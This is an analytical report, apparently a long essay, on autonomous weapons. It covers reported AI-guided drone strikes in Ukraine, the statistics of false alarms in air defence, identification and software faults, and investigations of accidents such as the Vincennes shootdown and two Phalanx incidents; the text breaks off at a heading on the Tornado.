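Recognition software searches the camera picture for the categories in its training images, such as "military truck", "person" or a type of fuel tank, rather than for enemies in general, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Software that counts trucks for a reconnaissance unit can therefore also guide a munition to a truck. Some loitering munitions already used stored images to search for particular types of target in 2022, according to Fortune (2022), though an operator still chose whether to attack.

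An engineer may be able to switch a system from vehicles to people just by adding a category to its software or turning on one it already has. Before an anti-drone turret that aims by camera could aim at soldiers, it would need new training images, and its barrel would have to be allowed to point lower. It might still not recognise soldiers reliably, since people crouch, hide behind walls and wear different clothes.

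Outsiders can't see such a change by looking at the weapon. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) argues that military institutions have the same difficulty. They set rules for equipment, buy it and maintain it for years, and they did not plan for software updates that might expand its abilities a week later. Testing could become even harder if weapons keep learning in the field, because the range of things they recognise could drift without anyone editing a list. Homeland Security News Wire raises this possibility but adds that the recent incidents in Ukraine did not involve such learning.

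### Moving a defence forward

A missile battery with a range of 100 km cannot reach a neighbour's airspace from 120 km behind the border. If its crew moves it to 20 km from the border, it can reach 80 km into that airspace with the same missiles and software. In May 2023 Ukrainian forces reportedly moved Patriot missiles close to the Russian border and shot down several military aircraft over the Russian region of Bryansk. People chose the position and planned the ambush, but the firing mode the crew used is not public. Ukraine was still defending itself, and Patriot was still shooting down aircraft, as it was designed to do, but it now struck them over Russia, before they reached Ukraine.

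From 2007, Israel installed remotely operated machine guns in pillboxes a few hundred metres apart along the fence around Gaza. The system is called Sentry Tech, or Roeh-Yora, Hebrew for "sees-fires". Israel built it to guard the fence, but each gun can cover an area nearly 1,500 metres deep, so its operators can also shoot a person who is still well inside Gaza.

The Israeli gun can find a target and stay aimed at it, but a soldier at a remote station has to give the command to fire. Soldiers have shot dozens of people with it, and the first reported killing was in the war of December 2008. Israeli sources say the approval process can take less than two minutes and that soldiers use the guns mostly for warning shots. The available descriptions of how soldiers use the system all include a human command, although press headlines called the area an "auto kill zone", which suggests that the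 gun fires by itself.

The evidence about the Korean guns is less clear. The SGR-A1, which Samsung Techwin developed for the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, can detect and follow an intruder. Some press and academic accounts say it can also fire by itself, but a company spokesman denied this in 2010. The maker of the Super aEgis II, by contrast, says its gun can fire automatically, but no outsider has publicly verified its claim that every customer requires a human command. There is no well-documented case of either gun firing at a person by itself.

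If the maker is right about the Super aEgis II, a customer could change a setting to turn it from a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one that attacks people, without moving it or adding anything to it. A gun at the gate of an airbase has more chances to misidentify civilians as soldiers than one facing an empty minefield, because drivers, cleaners and lost tourists are in front of it every day.

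### A larger area and a longer search

The Harpy, a loitering munition that Israel Aerospace Industries has sold since the 1990s, attacks air-defence radars. Before launch, a crew gives it a search area and a list of radar signals. The Harpy flies to the area, circles, searches for a transmission that matches the list, and dives on the source. No operator selects the individual radar, so the Harpy is an autonomous weapon system under the American definition.

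The Harpy is designed to attack, although the radar it destroys is usually part of a defence. The air force that launches it may also see the mission as a way to protect its own pilots from missiles. Like a ship's automatic gun, the Harpy compares a few physical measurements with limits that people set beforehand, but it can search a distant area for hours.

Air-defence radars emit distinctive signals, so the Harpy is less likely to mistake a harmless object for its target than a weapon that uses a camera to find trucks. But the signal only identifies the model of radar, so if both armies have bought the same model, the Harpy may attack a friendly one that has moved into the search area. It also can't detect whether the radar is beside a block of flats. The same company's later Harop has a camera and a data link, so an operator can choose the target or call off the attack.

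A larger search area and a longer search both increase the risk. Suppose that harmless transmitters that a seeker could mistake for targets appear at random across a region, and that the seeker detects every transmitter in its search area. Widening the search radius from 10 km to 30 km makes the area nine times larger, and extending the search from half an hour to three hours makes it six times longer. Together, these changes create up to 54 times as many chances of detecting a harmless transmitter.

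A camera drone sees only the strip of ground below it, so the number of objects it examines depends mostly on how long and how fast it flies. A larger search area is still riskier, because the commander knows less about what is in it. That knowledge also goes out of date. A road that had no civilians on it at launch may have an ambulance or a column of refugees on it three hours later.

### Carrying on without a radio link

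Jamming is common on the Ukrainian front, so designers have to decide what a drone should do if it loses contact with its pilot. It can fly home, land, circle until the link returns, or destroy itself. It can also finish an attack on the target the pilot had chosen, or search for a target of its own.

dev.ua reports that until recently, both armies used AI mainly to finish attacks on targets a pilot had chosen. But software that can find a pilot's chosen truck again after losing sight of it behind trees already has much of the capability needed to find a truck by itself. Armies are under strong pressure to take that step, because jamming the link can't stop a drone that doesn't need one.

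On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had selected its own target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) recounts that the newspaper relied on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this drone and others that struck the city.

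The investigators found cameras in the drones but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, modules for robotics and computer vision that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said that the data on one module was not encrypted. The module held images of the terrain and code that, according to the experts, showed which kinds of object the software had been trained to attack, including propane tanks.

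Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that missing antennas alone would not prove that a drone selects its own target, since it might just follow a programmed route. The terrain images don't prove this either, because a drone can compare them with its camera picture to navigate when satellite signals are jammed. The code is much stronger evidence, because a drone that only flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need to recognise a propane tank. But the public description of the code comes from specialists on one side of the war.

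The evidence about Molniya drones in general is also stronger than the evidence about the one that killed three people. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographed modules were its product, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the fatal drone. Meduza describes the unencrypted module as coming from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* mentions modules in the wreckage of other Russian drones. The conclusion about the fatal drone therefore rests partly on its resemblance to the others. The resemblance makes the conclusion likely, but a published examination of that drone's own computer would be more convincing.

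According to Rzeczpospolita, Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that if the findings were confirmed, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. The Insider reports her judgement without that condition.

Headlines such as *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) leave out the operators' role. According to The Insider, operators had sent the drone to a specific filling station, where the software then selected an object. If the software could attack only the tanks at that station, the drone was arguably semi-autonomous, because the operators had selected the target and the software only chose the point to hit. If it would have dived on any propane tank it came across, it was autonomous. International Business Times reports that operators sent it only to the general vicinity, which fits the autonomous reading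 better.

The drone also missed. It failed to get around a building near the station, hit the wall and exploded, so the immediate cause of the deaths seems to have been a steering error. There is no sign that the software mistook a person or a car for a tank. If the drone had hit the propane, it might have killed more people. The Russian operators' intent is unknown, so it is unclear whether this was an unintended engagement. But they had sent an explosive drone to a place where civilians buy fuel, so civilian deaths were foreseeable even if the drone worked perfectly.

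Ukraine has run its own tests of fully autonomous systems. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the systems had attacked fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea without killing any civilians, according to *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, an article on the news site Censor.net.

On 10 June 2026, a month before the Zaporizhzhia strike, New Scientist published another report of drones killing without a radio link, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* attributes the claim to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said that in 2024 a crew had switched ten quadcopters to a "Terminator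 mode" and sent them to the front near Bakhmut with no link or video. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) puts the reported death toll at two Russian soldiers.

AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying of the drone, "Everything it sees will be killed." If that is accurate, the software did not distinguish soldiers from civilians, or fighters from men trying to surrender. Whether it wrongly killed anyone would have depended entirely on who was in the area that people had chosen.

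| | Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Near Bakhmut, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who says that software selected the target | Ukrainian officials, drone experts and investigators | The owner of the company that made the drones |
| Public physical evidence | Two similar drones, photographs of their computers, and a description of the code | None |
| What people did | Sent the drone to a filling station or its vicinity | Chose the area, switched on the mode and launched ten drones |
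| What the software reportedly did | Selected an object at the station, but failed to reach it | Searched for targets and attacked them |
| Reported dead | Three named civilians | Two unnamed soldiers |

The Zaporizhzhia strike is much better documented than the Ukrainian test. Nobody disputes that three people died there, and the main uncertainty is how the drone selected its target. The only source for the deaths in the Ukrainian test is Kokhanovskyy, who has a commercial interest in a reputation for deadly drones. There is no video from the quadcopters, and he has not publicly explained how anyone learned of the deaths. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and its official position is that it does not field such weapons. Kokhanovskyy's claim was awkward for his own government because it contradicts that position, which is a modest reason to take it seriously. He also said that his company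 had not repeated the trial.

Small Wars Journal warns that attacks without a data link may leave investigators no video or operator's log. Much of the evidence may then have to come from unexploded drones recovered by the other side, as it did in Zaporizhzhia.

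## Why does a defensive system fire at the wrong target?

How often a defensive system fires at the wrong target depends on its accuracy and on how many harmless objects it observes. The second factor is easy to overlook, but even a very accurate system can be wrong in half of its alarms if it observes enough harmless objects.

### When attackers are rare

Suppose a system is following 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile. Its classifier, the software that sorts hostile tracks from harmless ones, flags 99% of the hostile tracks and 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore raises about 10 correct alarms (99% of 10) and about 10 false ones (1% of 990). If 500 of the tracks are hostile, the same classifier raises 495 correct alarms and 5 false ones.

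| | 10 hostile tracks in 1,000 | 500 hostile tracks in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 9.9 | 495 |
| False alarms | 9.9 | 5 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 50% | 1% |

The radar and software are identical in both columns, and only the base rate, the share of tracks that are hostile, differs. An alarm multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by 99, which is 99% divided by 1%. If the odds start at 10 to 990, an alarm makes them even. If they start at 500 to 500, an alarm makes them 99 to 1.

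A crew that trains for heavy attack learns that alarms are nearly always right, which is true in the exercise but not on an ordinary day. Quiet periods also last much longer than attacks, so many more harmless tracks appear on the radar. Hostile tracks are just as rare in mixed airspace, where a few attackers fly among airliners and friendly jets, but the crew's task is harder because some of the alarms are real.

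The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, reviewed how the Patriot missile system performed in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles, probably with complete success, but also shot down two friendly aircraft. At 4,000 to 1, the classifier in the earlier example would give about 40 false alarms for each correct one. To make only a tenth of its alarms false, engineers would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 36,000.

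The number of sorties differs from the number of tracks because some aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several. The board estimated that the 60 or so batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could cause a death. With three million observations, a one-in-a-million fault would occur about three times. The board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation was well suited to a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to this campaign. Training also favored missile defense. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to follow everything else in the air.

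### How much evidence is enough to fire?

A false alarm becomes a mistaken engagement only if the evidence passes the engagement threshold. A simple cost comparison shows where that threshold should be. Let p be the probability that a track is hostile, Cf the cost of hitting a harmless object, and Cm the cost of letting a hostile one through. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Cf, because it does harm only if the object is harmless. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × Cm. Firing is the cheaper choice when

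p × Cm > (1 − p) × Cf,

which rearranges to

p > Cf / (Cf + Cm).

The threshold is 50% if Cm and Cf are equal, and 10% if Cm is nine times Cf. At a 10% threshold, the crew should fire at some tracks that are probably harmless. For every ten tracks that just reach this threshold, the crew would on average hit nine harmless objects to stop one attacker.

Fear of attack makes firing more likely in two ways, without any technical fault. First, it raises Cm. A captain who has just heard that a missile sank another ship may judge a miss to be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which lowers the threshold to 1%. In the quiet case above, 1% of tracks are hostile, so every track would be at the threshold before the radar had measured its speed or course.

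Fear also raises the crew's estimate of p. Suppose a track is descending towards the ship, and hostile tracks do this five times as often as harmless ones. A crew that expects 1 track in 100 to be hostile should estimate a probability of about 5% that this one is. If a warning has led the crew to expect 1 in 10, the estimate should be about 36%. With a 10% threshold for firing, the crew holds fire without the warning and shoots with it. An outdated or mistaken warning has the same effect as an accurate one.

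Drone-detection software shows a similar trade-off between false alarms and misses. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained seven versions of YOLO, a widely used family of image detectors, to find drones in thermal video. One version missed 42% of the drones, and 37% of its detections were false. A larger version missed 54%, but only 3% of its detections were false. The researchers think the first version was more permissive rather than better. These results are for single frames, whereas a working defence would combine many frames with radar.

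The formula assumes that a shot always stops an attacker. If an interceptor works only half the time, firing prevents half as much harm, and the 10% threshold rises to about 18%. The formula also has no option to wait, although five more seconds of tracking may show whether the target is an attacker. It treats each shot separately, so it leaves out the interceptors that the crew may need later and the possibility that the shot could widen a conflict. It also omits debris from a correct hit and the legal limits on force.

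The costs are partly guesswork. *Managing Inherent Risk*, by Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026), separates the unintended harm a defence causes from the harm attackers do if nobody stops them. They call the second extremely hard to calculate because it depends on what other people will do. The people estimating the costs may also be in danger. A ship's crew risks its own lives if it underestimates Cm, but those of people aboard an airliner if it underestimates Cf. Braun and colleagues also warn that a good overall balance of risk can hide unacceptable behaviour in particular conditions. For example, a battery that protects a city from missiles may still be unsuitable for defending a busy air corridor.

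### Faults in identification and tracking

The 1% false-alarm rate in the example is an average, and technical faults can make the rate much higher for a particular aircraft. A friendly aircraft's IFF reply can be lost even when its transponder works and its codes are current. The aircraft's wing may block the antenna during a turn, or several replies may arrive together and garble one another.

The computer can also assign an IFF reply to the wrong aircraft when two are close together, because any suitable transponder in the query's beam can answer. The friendly aircraft then appears not to have replied, and the other appears friendly.

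The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4, the IFF system the military used in 2003, "performed very poorly". The problem had already shown up in exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The Register (2004) reported that a British defence minister linked the loss of one of the two aircraft to an IFF failure. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, says the newer Mode 5 has better signal processing and secure, encrypted data exchange. But according to DOT&E's description of its mission, Mode 5 still identifies only friendly platforms that carry a transponder and are within line of sight.

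Radars sometimes track things that aren't there. Reflections or signals from another radar can produce false echoes over several sweeps, and the software may join them into a track. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that a false missile track, probably caused by electromagnetic interference, preceded one of the Patriot shootdowns. An interceptor fired at a false track may lock on to a real aircraft nearby.

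The system can also mistake one aircraft for two. If two radars report slightly different positions for it, the computer may not merge the reports and may show two tracks instead. An IFF reply may then mark one track as friendly and leave the other looking like an intruder that has not replied. A missile fired at that second track would fly towards the friendly aircraft.

Misaligned sensors make duplicate tracks more likely. A radar whose bearing is off by 1 degree will place an aircraft 100 km away about 1.7 km from its true position. A two-second clock error can shift the displayed position of a jet flying at 250 metres per second by 500 metres. The display may also show an aircraft outside its safe corridor when it is actually inside.

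Crews can catch some of these errors by comparing their tracks with those of other units, provided the data links work. When a link fails, a battery stops receiving identifications from other radars and recent changes to flight plans. The software may keep moving an old track forward at its last known speed, but a jet can fly 15 km in a minute and may have turned. The Defense Science Board found that in Iraq, the links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors were so poor that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Even the connection to its own battalion headquarters was sometimes weak.

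An enemy can cause many of these faults deliberately. Jamming fills a receiver with noise, so a radar may lose an aircraft it had identified and pick it up again as a new, unknown track. False satellite-navigation signals may lead a friendly pilot out of a safe corridor unknowingly. Decoys copy the few measurements that a defence relies on, such as a missile's speed or radar echo, and use up time and ammunition that the crew needs for real targets.

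Scharre stresses that weapon operators face enemies who try to make the system fail, while operators of power stations and airliners seldom do. An enemy who learns how a weapon reacts can provoke that reaction on purpose. Peacetime tests may therefore underestimate error rates in war, because an enemy can look for the conditions in which a system performs worst.

Finally, the software may contain errors. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce coding errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines. At that rate, a program the size of the F-35 fighter's, which has more than 20 million lines, would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would probably never matter, but some may appear only in conditions that nobody tested. In 1991, Patriot's software had a timing error that made its tracking less accurate the longer the computer ran. A US General Accounting Office report, quoted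 in the AI Incident Database, attributes the failure to intercept a Scud missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, to this fault. The fault caused a miss rather than a mistaken engagement, but an error in position can also lead a system to confuse one aircraft with another.

### Recognition software in unfamiliar conditions

Software that learns from images can also pick up patterns that separate the categories in its training images but have nothing to do with the target. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. With the vehicle blanked out of every image, a network could still name its type 63% of the time by recognising the ground around it, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

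This shortcut fails when the ground changes. A network that Shaya trained on two simple scenes identified 96.8% of vehicles in new images from those scenes, but only 22.8% in three cluttered scenes it had not seen. When Shaya hid the background during both training and testing, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%. The background had therefore caused some of the errors, but hiding it removed only a small share of them. A network that other researchers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, scoring 16.8% on the full images. The networks had to name one of 40 vehicle types, which is harder than telling tanks from cars, so these figures are not estimates of how often a weapon would hit the wrong vehicle.

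Gaps in the training data can also produce wrong labels. In another of Shaya's tests, the radar's downward viewing angle was 45 degrees from the nearest one in the training images, and the network identified 22.4% of the vehicles correctly. Shaya then added training images from the test angle for all but a few vehicle types. Accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, because the network assigned most of their images to types it had seen from that angle. By the same mechanism, an army that updates its library with new images of only enemy vehicles could make the system more likely to label friendly or civilian vehicles as enemy.

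Lenhard and colleagues found similar problems with drone detectors. When they tested detectors on their largest dataset, 3% of detections were false if the training images came from the same dataset. The figure reached 76% for one detector trained on other images. The detectors also repeatedly mistook aircraft for drones, and in one image a detector marked an aircraft but missed the actual drone. Part of the problem is that the public datasets contain labelling mistakes and images with text printed over them. But an army also changes the images its software receives when it buys a new camera or moves an automatic turret from the coast to a city.

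Better detection software still seems to need suitable training images. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on unpublished military footage from France and Norway. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not tell a tank from a van. The best one approached an average precision of 30%, a score that falls with missed objects, false detections and badly placed outlines. The researchers concluded that training on military images was still crucial.

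Such training helps less in bad conditions than a test on clear pictures would suggest. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) trained the final stage of a general image model on 18 types of military vehicle, which raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%. They then covered the pictures with increasing amounts of simulated snow, made of grey dots. Averaged over all amounts of snow, the model kept 54% of its clear-picture accuracy before the training and 36% after it. Multiplying these shares by the clear-picture accuracies gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before the training and 32% after it, a gain of about 2 percentage points, compared with 32 on clear pictures. The team ran each test once, so the small gain in snow may be chance.

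### The same fault in every copy

If an army buys 100 identical turrets, all of them have the same software faults. Suppose each turret has a 1% chance of failing on a given night. If the failures are independent, an average of one turret fails per night, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same night is less than one in ten million. If all the failures come from one shared fault with one shared trigger, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together. Both cases average one failure per night, so a report that gives only the average would hide the difference.

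With autonomous weapons, Scharre worries most about this kind of simultaneous failure. He measures a weapon's potential for damage by what it carries, how far and how fast it can attack, and how long people need to correct it. He then adds up the potential of all the copies in use. If headquarters needs two minutes to notice the pattern, find the cause and order a halt, a turret that fires every 10 seconds can make 12 mistaken engagements in that time. A hundred turrets can make 1,200 if they have enough ammunition and enough objects to shoot at.

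How far a failure spreads depends on its trigger as much as on the underlying fault. A broken transponder on one jet endangers that jet and affects only the batteries it passes, but a date, a faulty update, a new type of friendly drone or an enemy's false signal can trigger the same fault in every copy of a system at once. Scharre illustrates this with eight F-22 fighters whose computers shut down as they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment, though his source is a retired general's remarks on television.

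Scharre argues that people are more varied, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. This variety is a real advantage, but he may overstate it because crews share manuals, displays and training. The gap in the Patriot officers' training, for example, affected the whole force. Similarly, a thousand operators who see the same wrong label may well make the same decision.

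Different software can still have the same weaknesses. Lenhard and colleagues found that their seven detectors all failed in similar conditions, and that the choice of training images affected performance more than the choice of model. Two turrets from rival firms may therefore share a fault if both firms trained their software on the same images.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

Scharre draws on the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will always produce accidents, however hard people try to prevent them. Perrow thought this was true of systems that are both complex, so that small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's structure, though they may still be rare.

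Perrow's standard case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal shut down two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the backup system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this happened within 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the open one. Operators in the control room found the combination of these simple faults very hard to understand.

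In air defence, a missing IFF (identification friend or foe) reply, a duplicated track and a weak data link may each be harmless, but together they can make a friendly jet look like an attacker, and the crew may have only seconds to work out why. Requiring human approval gives people some time to catch a wrong identification before launch, and automatic fire removes that time. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, 2016) suggests that pairing people with machines would not be enough by itself to prevent unintended harm.

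Other researchers reply that some organisations run dangerous and complex technology for long periods with very few accidents. These "high-reliability organisations" defer to whoever knows most about a problem, whatever their rank, and study their failures. They also shift between central and local control as the situation requires. The usual military examples are the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines, and some scholars have proposed the same model for autonomous weapons. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, describes the debate.

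These examples show that accident rates depend heavily on how people organise the work, but they are less convincing as a model for air defence. A carrier's crew launches and lands aircraft daily and can learn from each small error. An air-defence crew may go years without facing a real attack, so it has to learn from exercises, in which the proportion of hostile contacts may be unrealistic. It may also have to deal with an enemy sending false signals, which a carrier's flight-deck crew usually does not.

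Perrow's theory has a different weakness. It is hard to test, because even after a long record without accidents, one could still happen. The theory also doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, and a commander choosing between two systems needs to know whether to expect a mistaken engagement every year or every century.

*Machine Failing* criticises both schools for starting only after a system is in service. It cites a study of military aviation accidents that found 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions were made at the concept stage. When contractors write software to a fixed specification and soldiers first try it late in development, changing a bad design is slow and expensive. John Hawley, the Army psychologist who worked on Patriot, recalled an early control panel so sensitive that an insect could change its settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had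 already spent the money.

The article uses the 1991 timing fault as evidence against both theories. Specialists had already found the fault and written a correction, so the accident was hardly the result of an unforeseeable combination of failures. They did not hurry the correction because they doubted that crews would run the computer for long periods without restarting it. This is good evidence against calling every software accident "normal". The article's further claim, that a better Army culture could not have prevented the failure, is less convincing. A clear order to restart the computers every few hours would have kept the error small, and high-reliability organisations are supposed to be good at passing on such warnings.

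## What did the investigations of accidents from 1988 to 2007 find?

Writers on autonomous weapons often cite seven accidents from 1988 to 2007, but the public evidence about them is very uneven. American investigators of the first, in which a warship shot down an Iranian airliner, had tapes of the ship's radar data for every second of the flight. Britain published a six-page summary of its inquiry into the loss of a Tornado jet, while the American summary on the loss of a Navy fighter barely explains what happened. Most public information about two accidents with Phalanx guns is secondhand.

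### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus A300 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US inquiry. Fogarty (1988), in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, compared the ship's tapes with the crew's reports. The tapes and the reports differed on most of the points that had made the aircraft look hostile.

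| | Ship's recordings | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use | Also Mode II, a military reply that the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, at 7,800 feet |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor, about 3 miles from its centre | Off the usual line and moving into an attack position |

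The F-14 label came from a single radio reply. As the Airbus left the runway, a sailor set his IFF equipment to read replies from the area around the airfield. The area did not move with the aircraft, and he did not change the setting for almost 90 seconds. In that time he picked up a military reply, probably from an aircraft on the ground, since atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far. He announced an F-14 over the ship's internal circuit. Another crew member then tagged the track "F-14" on the large display, which showed the crew's mistaken label from then on.

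The main Aegis computer attaches each IFF reply to a track, and it never recorded a military reply from the Airbus. The sailor responsible for the air picture queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III. That should have raised doubts that the aircraft was military, but it couldn't prove the aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III.

The same sailor later reported, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending, though his own screen would have shown it climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new data to fit their beliefs. Fogarty also allowed that the sailor may have read out only the shrinking distance, which others took for altitude, or may have confused the two figures on his screen. The 7,800 feet that several of the crew remembered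 was the altitude of the falling airliner 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

The captain, William Rogers, decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the aircraft. He spent much of that time on the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and when the ship turned to aim the other, books and equipment were thrown off the desks. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The large displays could not show altitude. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence had the correct altitude on his console but passed on the spoken reports without looking at it.

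People carried out every step of the launch. A supervisor asked for confirmation of the order and pressed a button to authorise firing, and Rogers turned the firing key. He had told his superiors he meant to shoot when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he waited until it was about 10 miles away. The ship's Phalanx guns played no part. One was out of order and the other was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" setting on.

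Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. This makes the Vincennes an awkward example of automation bias, since the crew trusted one another's reports over the computer's accurate data. Aegis still contributed to the error by giving an operator an IFF reading that he could easily attach to the wrong aircraft, and by leaving the most useful number off the main displays. Fogarty recommended changing both.

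His superiors disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last of them "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that one more piece of information would have settled the matter. He argued that without the F-14 label the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

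The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had also heard that the aircraft was an F-14, but he judged it no threat because it was not heading for his ship, gave off no fighter radar signals, and was of a type with little ability to attack ships. His judgment is some evidence against Crowe, though the comparison is imperfect because the aircraft was heading for the Vincennes. Cox (2018), a US Navy historian, adds in *The Fog of War* that the captain did not pass on his view because he assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture from its more advanced radar.

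Cox also explains the "descending" reports differently. The airliner's track number changed during the flight from 4474 to 4131, and the system gave the old number to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, the answer described the jet instead of the airliner. Fogarty's own timeline partly supports this, because one operator briefly called up 4474 and saw a speed of 448 knots, close to the figure in the crew's later report. But the system dropped that track within about 40 seconds, before the airliner came within 15 miles, and according to Crowe the false altitude reports to the captain began after that point. The reused number may explain some of the earlier confusion, but it does not explain the last reports well.

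Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no discipline. Crist nevertheless wrote a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser, but the defense secretary had it withdrawn. The inquiry was not independent, since Fogarty was a senior officer on Crist's staff. He also had neither the airliner's flight recorder nor its wreckage. According to Cox, the first public version of the report left out that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats. The tapes are still very strong evidence of what the machine recorded, but they are weaker evidence that Rogers acted prudently, because that depends partly on how he came to be in a gunfight under an air corridor.

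### Two Phalanx accidents

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions in Kuwait when Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* records that the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot the missile down. None of the American Phalanx guns fired. Missouri's four were in automatic mode, and the missile was out of range of the one on the frigate USS Jarrett, according to The War Zone.

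The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes the accident, which happened that afternoon. Another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke ashore and warned that a missile was probably on its way. The smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips that draws missiles away, and it came down between the two American ships. Jarrett's crew had already set the ship's Phalanx gun to engage automatically. The gun locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of its rounds hit Missouri.

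A later Pentagon summary reports four hits and no injuries, but it attributes the burst to a real incoming Silkworm missile. If The War Zone's sequence of events is right, there was no incoming missile. By that account, people raised a false alarm, launched the chaff and set the gun to automatic, and the gun then picked a target and fired by itself. Chaff drifts with the wind once it has spread, so it's unclear how it passed Phalanx's minimum-speed test for targets, and public accounts don't explain it.

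In the second accident, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft with its Phalanx on 4 June 1996, during the RIMPAC exercise in the Pacific (Newdick, 2021, *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*). The A-6 was towing a target for the ship's gunners, and the gun locked on to the aircraft instead of the target. Both crew members ejected and survived.

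Investigators reportedly concluded that the ship's gunnery officer gave the order to fire before the A-6 had left the area the gun could engage. If so, the Phalanx selected the wrong object after a person started the firing. A Phalanx cannot identify which of two objects on the same cable is the intended target, so the exercise was safe only if the officer waited for the aircraft to get clear. No full report of the inquiry is easily available, so it is unclear why he didn't wait.

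### The Tornado

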